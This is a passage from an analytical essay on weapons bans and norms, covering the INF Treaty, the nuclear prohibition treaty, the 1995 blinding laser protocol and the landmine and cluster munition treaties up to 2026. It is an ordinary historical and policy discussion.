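In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless talks about the Soviet SS-20s succeeded. Millions of Europeans marched against both sides' missiles. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles. This proposal, known as the zero option, resembled the protesters' demand, though some of the officials who supported it expected Moscow to refuse, which it did. The American missiles arrived in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

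Four years later, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles.

Supporters of the deployment say the treaty proved them right. The new missiles could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, so Soviet leaders had a strong reason to give up the SS-20s in exchange for the new missiles' removal. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, NATO would have had much less to offer. Cortright replies that the treaty's terms matched the demands on the protesters' placards. Neither argument explains why Moscow rejected the zero option in 1981 but accepted it in 1987, when the American missiles had been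 in place since 1983.

The main change was in the Soviet leadership. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and made concessions his predecessors had refused. He accepted unequal cuts and foreign inspectors, and in February 1987 he stopped insisting that the United States first limit its missile defence programme.

Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a motive to seek a deal. The Soviet economy was growing slowly, the armed forces took a large share of it, and oil prices collapsed in 1986. He needed calmer relations with the West to free money for reform. But earlier Soviet leaders had faced a stagnant economy without making such an offer, and the intermediate-range missiles were a small part of the military budget. Economic trouble can therefore explain his wish for a deal better than the particular deal he chose.

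*Seismic Impact* (Reed 2024) argues that Western scientists and disarmament advocates influenced Gorbachev's advisers, who took up common security, the idea that neither side can be safe while the other feels threatened. In 1986 American scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban. Campaigners thus had some effect on what Soviet leaders thought they would gain and lose, as Meselson had on American officials, but only because Gorbachev was willing to listen. Without him, the protests would probably have changed Reagan's language and a few budgets, but not the number of missiles in Europe. No one can say exactly how much of the credit the movement deserves.

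### Arsenals after the Cold War

Reed puts the world's total at about 63,000 warheads in 1985 and about 12,500 in early 2024. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers had less reason to fear each other and the mass protests had faded. The superpowers also gave up little security, because a state that can destroy its rival with several hundred warheads can scrap thousands of its 20,000 without weakening its deterrent.

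These limits have lapsed as rivalry between the nuclear powers has returned. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, which capped each country's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550, expired in February 2026. It was the last nuclear arms control treaty between the two, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). No such treaty ever covered China, which had built up to about 600 warheads by early 2025.

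The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states spent more than $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports that they have since increased their spending and continued to resist commitments to disarm.

### The 2017 prohibition treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The five states that already had them promised to pursue disarmament but set no deadline. By the 2010s many governments had lost patience. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, borrowed the methods of the campaign against landmines. Its members talked about burned bodies and overwhelmed hospitals instead of the balance of forces, and they sought a treaty that the nuclear powers could not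 block.

In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory. The treaty took effect in January 2021. By September 2026 it had 75 full members and 25 more signatories (Kawasaki, 2026, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*). Another state had joined the process by December.

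All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, as have the other members of NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the nine are the critical states for this ban. Most of the treaty's members gave up nothing by joining, since they had already renounced nuclear weapons in 1968 or soon after.

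A nuclear-armed state would take a large risk by joining while its rivals kept their weapons. In terms of the earlier game, *l* is far larger than it was for expanding bullets, so the stigma of possession would have to be correspondingly large. The states that have given up nuclear weapons did so for reasons other than stigma. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as the Cold War threat on its borders disappeared and white rule was ending. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in return for money and security assurances. Russia later invaded it, which may make other governments less willing to disarm.

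### Pressure through banks and allies

Supporters of the treaty do not expect the nuclear powers to sign soon. They argue that a ban can slowly make the weapons harder to finance, host and justify publicly. CSIS offers the Geneva Protocol as a precedent, since it helped bring about the later treaties under which states destroyed their chemical and biological weapons. But most of the major military powers signed the Protocol, and they later had nuclear weapons to fall back on, which a state giving up its nuclear weapons would not have.

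There is some evidence of financial pressure on companies that make nuclear weapons. In 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its investments in them. Such decisions make the stigma visible, but the companies' main customers are governments, which can keep paying them regardless of what investors think. Banks and funds in democracies are also much easier to shame than the state enterprises that build Russian, Chinese and North Korean weapons.

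America's allies are a more promising target, because the United States needs their bases and political support. According to CSIS, American officials warned NATO governments in a leaked memo of October 2016 that a ban could have "wide-ranging" effects on security relationships. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of the treaty's members.

The war in Ukraine then pushed the allies away from the treaty. Germany and Norway did not attend its third meeting in 2025. Sweden, which had voted for the treaty in 2017, joined NATO in 2024 and came under its nuclear protection.

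The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that António Guterres warned them that nuclear risks were rising and appealed to the remaining states to ratify. The members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They can help survivors without the nuclear powers, but disarmament requires those powers to take part.

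## Blinding lasers: a ban before use

No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty that bans them, but in October 1995 the countries developing blinding lasers agreed to ban them before any army had widely deployed them. Campaigners against newer weapons often cite the laser ban as proof that governments can act in time, but how much it proves depends on how much those countries wanted the weapon.

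Armies have used lasers to measure the distance to targets since the 1960s, and later began using them to guide bombs and missiles. The eye focuses a beam of visible or near-infrared light onto a point on the retina, which makes the light about 100,000 times more intense. Even a low-energy laser can therefore burn the retina or burst blood vessels in less time than it takes to blink. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more of the light. Goggles protect the wearer only if their makers know which wavelength the enemy will use.

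### The Red Cross campaign

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal, on the grounds that it caused unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that a few interested states opposed the resolution and that most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference agreed only on a general appeal for care in developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the United Nations over the next two years, again without success. In a memorandum reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), American military lawyers then cited these failures as evidence that other countries saw nothing wrong with the weapons.

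The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Engineers and eye specialists studied what the lasers could do, and doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding by laser, but most of those present favoured a new treaty.

The campaigners had a difficult case to make. Blinding lasers don't kill, and they can be aimed at soldiers without hitting civilians. Many officials readily accepted limits that protected civilians but doubted that there should be any on how an army injures enemy soldiers. Supporters of the weapons argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Peters (1996) replies in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit. About half of wounded soldiers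 return to duty within 50 days, whereas a soldier blinded by a laser would not recover. He would also be an easy target for ordinary gunfire, so lasers might not save many lives.

In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. This grafted the case against lasers onto the case against gas, and gave the campaign real victims to show before lasers had blinded many people. Doctors' associations, veterans' groups and organisations for the blind joined the call for a ban.

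The campaign against landmines gave opponents of blinding lasers a forum. Public anger about mines had led governments to prepare a review of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Sweden pressed hard for the review to consider new weapons as well. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed having one at all. But CCW members decide by consensus, so one country could block it.

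### The Pentagon changes its mind

Doswald-Beck thinks two weapons helped the campaign in 1995, because officials could no longer assume that blinding lasers were far in the future. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, advertised one of them, the ZM-87 "laser disturber", at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the main uses, and the company gave a range of two to three kilometres for injuries to the naked eye. The other, the American Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), fitted on a rifle and was about to go into production for the US Army. Its official purpose was to find and disable optical equipment, but it could blind a person up to a kilometre away.

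Human Rights Watch, a New York campaigning group, investigated the American programmes and gave its findings to the press and Congress. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had already asked the government to support a ban. President Clinton told them in February that negotiations on lasers might distract from landmines. Peters, who represented Human Rights Watch at the CCW talks, was unconvinced because the same three politicians were leading the effort in Congress against landmines.

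| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Human Rights Watch publishes details of ten American laser weapon programmes |
| 31 July | 51 members of Congress urge the defence secretary, William Perry, to support a ban |
| 31 August | The army awards a $16.8 million contract for the first LCMS units |
| 1 September | Perry prohibits lasers designed to blind permanently and supports negotiations |
| 5 October | The Pentagon cancels the LCMS |
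| 13 October | CCW members adopt the protocol in Vienna |

The publicity and the pressure from the ICRC had prompted a high-level review at the Pentagon. Perry found few senior officers who thought blinding was useful or appropriate. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said that many people were uncomfortable with the weapons and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for them.

The new policy covered only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and only injuries to "unenhanced vision", meaning eyes not looking through equipment such as binoculars, so it looked at first like an attempt to save the LCMS. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published that month, warned that this wording would let every existing American programme continue. The warning proved wrong about the LCMS, which was cancelled in October. The Pentagon explained that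 Perry wanted the United States to take the lead in stopping the spread of a new weapon.

The Pentagon cancelled the weapon only five weeks after the army signed the contract. The lasers had not become less useful in that time, so low military value alone does not explain the cancellation. The campaign had forced senior officials to decide whether a minor programme was worth the embarrassment, much as public criticism had forced a review of biological weapons in 1969. The programme was easy to give up because it lacked strong support among senior officers.

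### What the protocol forbids

Article 1 bans the use of any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, even if blinding is only one of its combat functions. Eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses count as naked. French diplomats had understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let a state escape the ban by giving its weapon another purpose. The ICRC persuaded the negotiators to close this loophole by including the words about combat functions.

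Members also may not transfer such weapons to anyone, but they may still develop, make and store them. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The protocol has no inspections and no procedure for handling complaints.

Negotiators argued hardest over lasers built for other purposes. An early draft prohibited any use of a laser beam against eyesight as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. German diplomats replied that governments should worry more about the victims. The final text puts the duty on states, which must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanent blindness, including by training their troops.

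Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. This exemption could cover many injuries. A laser aimed at a camera may damage the camera, but one aimed at binoculars passes through the glass into the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is direct, not incidental, and so falls outside the exemption, though the text does not say so explicitly.

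The protocol also does not ban dazzlers, which are lasers meant to disrupt vision for a short time, for example to stop a driver approaching a checkpoint. A beam that dazzles a person far away can destroy the sight of someone closer. Some experts in the 1990s thought that a laser could hardly dazzle anyone in daylight without risking permanent damage. Some later dazzlers measure the distance to a person and reduce their power or switch off at close range.

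Soon after the protocol's adoption, a US Army lawyer argued that it prohibited only blinding soldiers en masse, not blinding an individual. Leahy and Evans protested, and in May 1996 Perry rejected this reading. He added that the Pentagon did not intend to pay for weapons it could not use.

### What states gave up

The United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons by 1995 without fully fielding any of them. It sent two types to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. According to Human Rights Watch, the army had still not worked out tactics for the weapons after two decades of research.

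A laser needs a line of sight, and smoke or dust weakens the beam. The operator can't easily tell whether he has hit anyone, or how far he missed. Watts notes that lasers could reach only targets that other direct-fire weapons could also reach, whereas flamethrowers can reach into bunkers and caves. Guided missiles and better gun sights were also making American forces more effective without blinding lasers.

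States kept the most valuable military lasers, including rangefinders and target designators. They could also keep dazzlers, which might stop an enemy without permanent injury, and high-energy lasers that destroy equipment or kill. The Just Security article *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* objects that the law forbids a laser that blinds a soldier but permits one that burns him to death. The distinction is hard to defend on humanitarian grounds, but it made the ban much easier for armies to accept.

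Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who also studies the nuclear taboo, takes a different view of what states sacrificed. She writes on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, that blinding lasers were of considerable military use and that many countries had invested in them. Some evidence supports her. Britain, China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia and Ukraine reportedly had research programmes, as did the United States. American military studies in the early 1980s described laser weapons as highly effective additions to an army's strength. The US Army planned to buy about 2,500 LCMS units for $275 million, and the Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it wanted for close combat.

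These plans show that parts of the armed forces wanted the weapons, but not that governments considered them important. A $275 million programme was small by Pentagon standards, and when Perry asked senior officers about the lasers, few defended them. Much of the interest also came from fear of other countries' lasers. The Marines worried that enemies could make it dangerous for American troops to look through the binoculars and gun sights they relied on heavily.

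That fear gave the United States a reason of its own to want a ban. Experts at the ICRC's last meeting expected rich countries to keep their lead for at most 20 or 30 years, and the ICRC thought that mass-produced lasers might cost no more than rifles. In the game set out earlier, a state might gain only 0.5 by using the lasers alone, lose 3 if only its rival uses them and lose 2.5 if both do. Its own lasers would hardly reduce its losses, because they do not protect its soldiers' eyes. A stigma cost of 0.5 would then be enough to make restraint at least as good as use, whatever the rival does.

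The protocol came before blinding lasers were widely deployed, but probably not before anyone had tried to blind an enemy with a laser. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain put lasers on warships to dazzle attacking pilots. American military intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured soldiers' eyes in the Iran-Iraq War, perhaps deliberately. In 1991 an American soldier in the Gulf saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight in his left eye. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the ICRC called him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon, though an ordinary rangefinder could have caused the same injury.

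### Laser incidents since the ban

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. By July 2015 it had 104 members, including China, Russia and, from 2009, the United States. North Korea, Iran and Syria were among the states that had not joined. Crootof wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (November 2015) that no member had ever broken the ban and that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in war.

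The next month, a Chinese military news site reportedly showed soldiers with portable devices that it called blinding laser weapons. If the description was accurate, China was still interested in the technology long after it welcomed the protocol. Owning such weapons does not violate the protocol, which bans only their use and transfer.

Most laser incidents governments have since reported happened outside war. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing lasers at American aircraft and causing minor eye injuries to two crew members. China denied this. In 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded sailors with a green laser. China said its crew had used a harmless device to measure distance. In November 2025 Britain accused the Russian ship *Yantar* of directing lasers at the pilots of a surveillance aircraft.

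None of these incidents is a proven breach, since nobody has shown that the lasers were designed to blind permanently. A breach would be hard to prove in such cases because an injured pilot can report a flash and a doctor can examine the damage, but neither can establish what the laser's designers intended.

Armies and navies have meanwhile bought more of the lasers that the ban permits. American troops used dazzlers in Iraq, and the US Navy has since fitted some destroyers with ODIN, a system that dazzles drones' sensors. Russia has put a dazzler called Filin on warships to disrupt enemy crews' vision. The spread of drones has made lasers more useful against cameras and other sensors, but it has not given armies much more reason to blind people. The ban has therefore not yet been tested by a large rise in the military value of blinding lasers.

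### The dispute over the precedent

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch presented the laser protocol to CCW delegates as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Its paper *Precedent for Preemption* points out that delegates in 1995 had raised many of the same concerns about blinding lasers, including public revulsion, harm to civilians and the spread of cheap weapons to terrorists. Some had also feared that a ban would hold back useful technology, but lasers for guiding weapons and for eye surgery continued to improve. The group suggests that the stigma may have helped restrain even states that never joined.

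Crootof replied within weeks that the comparison ignored the reasons the laser ban succeeded. Drawing on her own study of earlier weapons bans and on Watts's, she listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. They include a clear and narrow rule, other ways to achieve the same military result, and a weapon whose effects states already understand. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. In her judgement, autonomous weapons clearly met only one, the involvement of campaigners. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer later drew similar distinctions when they compared the campaigns against lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons.

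Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that this difference made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. Crootof objects that the same difference also makes states less willing to agree to one. Both can be right, because the weapons that campaigners have most reason to fear are often the ones that armies most want. The history of the laser protocol supports Crootof on what states will accept.

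The precedent is more useful as a guide to timing and drafting. The lawyer Natalie Nunn argues in *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that states should ban a narrow, clearly described function before armies depend on it, and strictly regulate related functions. The LCMS supports her point about timing. In October 1995 the army had only just ordered its first 50 working units and had no established tactics for them. If it had already trained soldiers to use 2,500, Perry would probably have met more resistance. But campaigners were too early in 1986, because most governments did not believe the weapons were coming.

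## Landmines and cluster munitions: the bans and the withdrawals

Few armies had ordered blinding lasers when governments banned them in 1995, but almost every army had anti-personnel mines. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa that banned these mines completely. No member left for more than 26 years after the treaty took effect. Then five countries near Russia withdrew because they thought they might need mines to slow an invasion.

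An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or touches a tripwire. It usually holds between 10 and 250 grams of explosive, enough to kill or blow off a foot, and it can stay active for decades after a war. Anti-tank mines are larger and normally need a vehicle's weight to set them off, and the Ottawa treaty does not ban them. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month in the mid-1990s. A mine bought for $3 cost between $200 and $1,000 to remove. United Nations teams cleared about 85,000 mines in 1994, while armies and armed groups laid at least 2 million new ones.

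### The road to Ottawa

In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines: Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Medico International, the Mines Advisory Group, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Several had seen the injuries first-hand while clearing mines or fitting artificial limbs in former war zones. Jody Williams, an American activist, coordinated the campaign, which grew to more than 1,000 groups within five years.

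Survivors were among the campaign's most persuasive speakers. Tun Channareth, a former Cambodian soldier who had lost both legs to a mine, told his story at conferences and to officials. In December 1997 he went to Oslo to help accept the Nobel Peace Prize, which the campaign shared with Williams. Mines also suited a moral campaign better than most weapons do, because the victims were mostly civilians and the link between the weapon and the injury was obvious. According to the ICRC, one in every 236 people in Cambodia was an amputee, compared with one in 22,000 in the United States.

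Campaigners first sought a ban through the CCW, whose members began reviewing its mine rules in Vienna in September 1995. The CCW worked by consensus, so any government could block a ban, and many wanted to. The ICRC complained that delegates usually defended whichever mines their own armies or manufacturers preferred. In May 1996 members settled for tighter restrictions. Armies could keep using anti-personnel mines if ordinary detectors could find them, and mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to self-destruct after a set time.

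Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them at the end of the meeting by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Canada worked with Austria, Norway, South Africa and other middle powers, and with the campaigners, who attended the negotiations as observers. Only governments that had declared their support for a ban could take part fully, and they could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, so no great power could block the text. Campaigners later used the same method for cluster munitions and tried to repeat it for autonomous weapons.

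At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and the right to leave the treaty during a war. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Neither did Russia, China, India or Pakistan. By leaving the consensus talks, the campaigners got a rule as clear as "no gas", but the states with the largest stocks of mines had not accepted it.

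Members of the treaty may not use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask for more time for clearance. They have destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington. Many members therefore gave up weapons they had, unlike most members of the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons. The treaty has no standing inspectorate. Members report on themselves each year, and the campaign publishes its own annual survey, the *Landmine Monitor*.

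### The Red Cross study of mine warfare

Campaigners also challenged the belief that armies needed mines. In January 1994, military experts at an ICRC meeting had agreed unanimously that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. Defence ministries made the same claim at the CCW talks, mostly without evidence. The ICRC therefore asked Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance, to compare the claim with what had happened in past wars.

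Blagden studied 26 conflicts since 1940. He had no access to classified records, so he relied on published histories, his own visits to minefields and material from other officers. He found no war in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome, and concluded that they usually had "little or no effect" on it. He thought they had, at best, marginal tactical value under demanding conditions.

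In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines of all kinds in Kuwait. American planners expected one division to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, but it took two hours. In Rhodesia, guerrillas used shovels to dig through a border minefield 25 metres wide in about two hours. The government widened the belt to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, but the guerrillas still got through. Chinese infantry in Korea and Iranian volunteers in the war with Iraq walked across minefields and accepted the casualties.

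Mines also injured the soldiers who laid them. In Korea, troops on the UN side wandered into their own minefields when fences fell, and some patrols were so afraid of the mines that they stopped at the edge. A minefield needed constant repair and could not stop anyone unless soldiers watched it and were ready to fire. Blagden suggested barbed wire, sensors and explosive charges that a soldier sets off by hand when he sees a target. South African forces had guarded a border with sensors and such charges, reportedly without killing any civilians by accident.

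In February 1996 Blagden and seven other serving and retired officers, each from a different country, met in Geneva and unanimously adopted the study's conclusions. By August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed them, including General Sir Peter de la Billière, who had commanded British forces in the Gulf War. The list was less representative than it looks, since 19 of the 55 came from Peru and Slovenia. Nobody on it came from the United States, Russia, China or any of the five countries that have since left the treaty.

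By then the ICRC had heard two groups of experts reach opposite conclusions, each unanimously, within about two years, so the choice of experts clearly mattered. The ICRC had also publicly supported a ban since February 1994, before it commissioned the study. It did print an objection from the Australian defence minister, who said his country's troops had carefully fenced, marked and recorded their minefields in Vietnam and cleared them before they left.

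Blagden's test was also hard to pass, because very few weapons decide the outcome of a war by themselves. A mine that delays an attack for an hour may save a platoon without affecting the result of the campaign. In a 1994 study for the Pentagon, the Institute for Defense Analyses asked instead when anti-personnel mines would be really valuable. It concluded that they would be in a defensive battle where the attackers get close, leave their vehicles and advance on foot, separately from their tanks. The institute doubted that future wars would be fought this way, and Blagden also thought that infantry on foot were becoming less important.

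Despite these weaknesses, the study helped the campaign by giving governments a military reason to do what the campaigners wanted on moral grounds. If mines were nearly useless, a minister could give them up without seeming careless of soldiers' lives. Nobody knows how many ministers the study persuaded, and some may have used it to justify a decision they had already made.

The ICRC later made its case more confidently. In 2004 ten officers, including two Ukrainians and an American, reviewed the study for the ICRC and endorsed it. They compared anti-personnel mines to "the sword, the pike and the horse" and said that weapons most armies had fielded since the 1970s had largely replaced the mines.

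### Bower's case for influence beyond the members

The political scientist Adam Bower argues that the mine ban treaty also changed the behaviour of states that never joined. This matters because the treaty would be weak evidence for the power of norms if it bound only states that did not need mines. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, he calls the ban a hard case for his theory because the strongest military powers opposed it or stood aside. He thinks a treaty can create expectations that outsiders have to respond to even while they reject its legal force.

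Bower's evidence includes several states outside the treaty that accepted a complete ban as a distant goal and adopted parts of it. E-International Relations' *Review* of his book shows that his claim is limited. Some states outside the treaty tried to replace the ban with looser rules that would let them keep certain mines. Production also became less common. The ICRC estimated in 1996 that more than 46 countries had made anti-personnel mines. By late 2025, 12 states outside the treaty were still developing, making or acquiring them, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

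The American record is Bower's best example. American forces scattered 117,634 mines during the 1991 Gulf War, by FCNL's count. Since then they have used anti-personnel mines only once, in a minor incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992 and has not made any since 1997, according to Landmine Monitor's *United States*, written after a policy change in 2022. It did this without joining the treaty, even as presidents repeatedly reversed official policy.

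| Year | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Clinton | Calls for their "eventual elimination" |
| 1997–98 | Clinton | Refuses to sign the Ottawa treaty but aims to join by 2006 |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Drops the aim of joining, and phases out mines that stay active indefinitely |
| 2014 | Obama | Rules out use outside Korea and again aims to join |
| 2020 | Trump | Allows self-destructing mines anywhere in the world |
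| 2022 | Biden | Restores the limit to Korea and the aim of joining |
| 2024 | Biden | Sends anti-personnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Again allows self-destructing mines anywhere |

Bower and a co-author examined the 2020 reversal in *Undermining Norms?* (Just Security, 2021). They found no sign that American forces had used anti-personnel mines since the change, and no money for new ones in the following year's budget. The Pentagon had finished its review in 2018 but did not announce the result until 2020, a delay they read as reluctance to face an outcry. Even the new policy reserved mines for "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". They concluded that the norm had turned mines from a normal weapon into an exceptional one.

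A simpler explanation is the kind of war the United States fought in those years. In Afghanistan and Iraq, its troops moved constantly, controlled the air and fought guerrillas among civilians they were trying to win over. Mines would have endangered their own patrols and helped them little. Korea was the only place where American planners expected to defend a fixed line against a mass attack, and the only exception every administration insisted on. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, identifies the defence of South Korea as the main reason the United States never joined.

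The norm may have caused some of this low usefulness. The United States has spent more than $2 billion since the late 1990s looking for alternatives to mines. Its remaining mines run on irreplaceable batteries, so its ability to use them declines each year that it buys no new mines. A commander who has no usable mines and no troops trained to lay them will find other ways to fight. The constructivist claim that stigma can make a weapon less useful through neglect has better support here than in most of the other cases.

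Other states outside the treaty adapted less. India and Pakistan laid mines along their border during the crisis of 2001–02. In 2021 Bower and his co-author described Myanmar as the only country still actively using anti-personnel mines, but within five years Russia, Iran and North Korea had all laid new ones. Bower's argument holds best for outsiders that care about being seen as law-abiding and have no pressing need for mines.

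### American mines for Ukraine and American policy in 2026

The war in Ukraine gave the United States a stronger reason to set the norm aside. In November 2024 Biden approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, although his own policy prohibited it. Officials said the mines would help Ukraine defend itself (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, told reporters that Russian units no longer led their attacks with armoured vehicles: "They lead with dismounted forces" (The Moscow Times, 2024).

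Austin was describing almost exactly the kind of battle the Institute for Defense Analyses had thought unlikely thirty years earlier. Drones had made armoured columns easy to find and destroy, so Russian infantry increasingly advanced in small groups on foot. Mines had become more useful even though the norm against them had not changed, and an administration that supported the norm broke a 32-year halt on exports. It tried to limit the damage by sending mines that become inactive after a set time, and Ukraine promised not to use them in populated areas.

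On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed a memo cancelling Biden's restrictions on landmines (Department of War, 2025). He called mines a "force multiplier" that slows an enemy and steers him towards American firepower while using fewer troops. Blagden examined the same claim in 1996 and found no conventional war that supported it. In the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argues that mines would not be useful on balance against any threat the United States faces.

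Hegseth's interim rules allow regional commanders to use mines anywhere, but only in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. The mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them if this fails. US forces still may not lay mines that stay active indefinitely, so part of the norm survived the change. Critics doubt that the safeguards work as well as the Pentagon says. FCNL cites government auditors' finding that the self-destructing mines of 1991 failed 150 times as often as the Pentagon had reported.

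Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days. In April 2026, after that deadline had passed, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked him what American policy was. The interim rules appear to have remained in force in late 2026. FCNL estimates that the United States keeps a stockpile of about 3 million anti-personnel mines.

Human Rights Watch wrote the letter after mines appeared near villages in Iran during the American and Israeli war there. Three independent experts identified them as American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines, which aircraft scatter from the Gator system. US Central Command declined to comment to CBS News. The Ottawa treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, and the United States is not a member. But Gator was built to scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, so Human Rights Watch asked whether anti-personnel mines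 had fallen too, which nobody has shown.

### The ban on cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives. They can hit troops or vehicles spread over a large area, but many of the small explosives fail to go off and then act much like mines. Campaigners emphasized this similarity to mines, a clear example of grafting. After Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in 2006, campaigners could also point to recent victims.

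Later that year, CCW members failed to agree to open negotiations, so Norway started separate talks, as Canada had done ten years earlier. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and it took effect in 2010. It bans using, making, storing and transferring the weapons. By March 2026, 124 states had signed or joined it, but the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India, Ukraine and most countries on Russia's western border had not.

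Both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022. The United States sent them to Ukraine from July 2023, mainly because it was running short of ordinary artillery shells. None of the three countries had joined the Convention, so none broke it. The military reason was again strong, because a single cluster shell can cover a wider area than an ordinary one, which matters to an army short of shells and facing infantry in the open.

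In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its government argued that Russia used these weapons freely and that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule them out in advance. The other four states that later left the mine ban had never joined the Convention. Finland and Poland, for example, had judged in 2008 that they needed the weapons.

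Some of the stigma remains even among states outside the Convention. When Iran fired missiles with cluster warheads at Israeli cities in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, condemned them as an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) points out that this contradicts his own government's position. Cooper evidently expected the accusation to hurt Iran, but the stigma had not stopped the Trump administration from recently agreeing to buy cluster munitions from Israel, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

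### Five countries leave the mine ban

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the norm against mines more severely than anything before it. The treaty and the moral argument had not changed, but several members now saw a Russian attack on them as a serious possibility.

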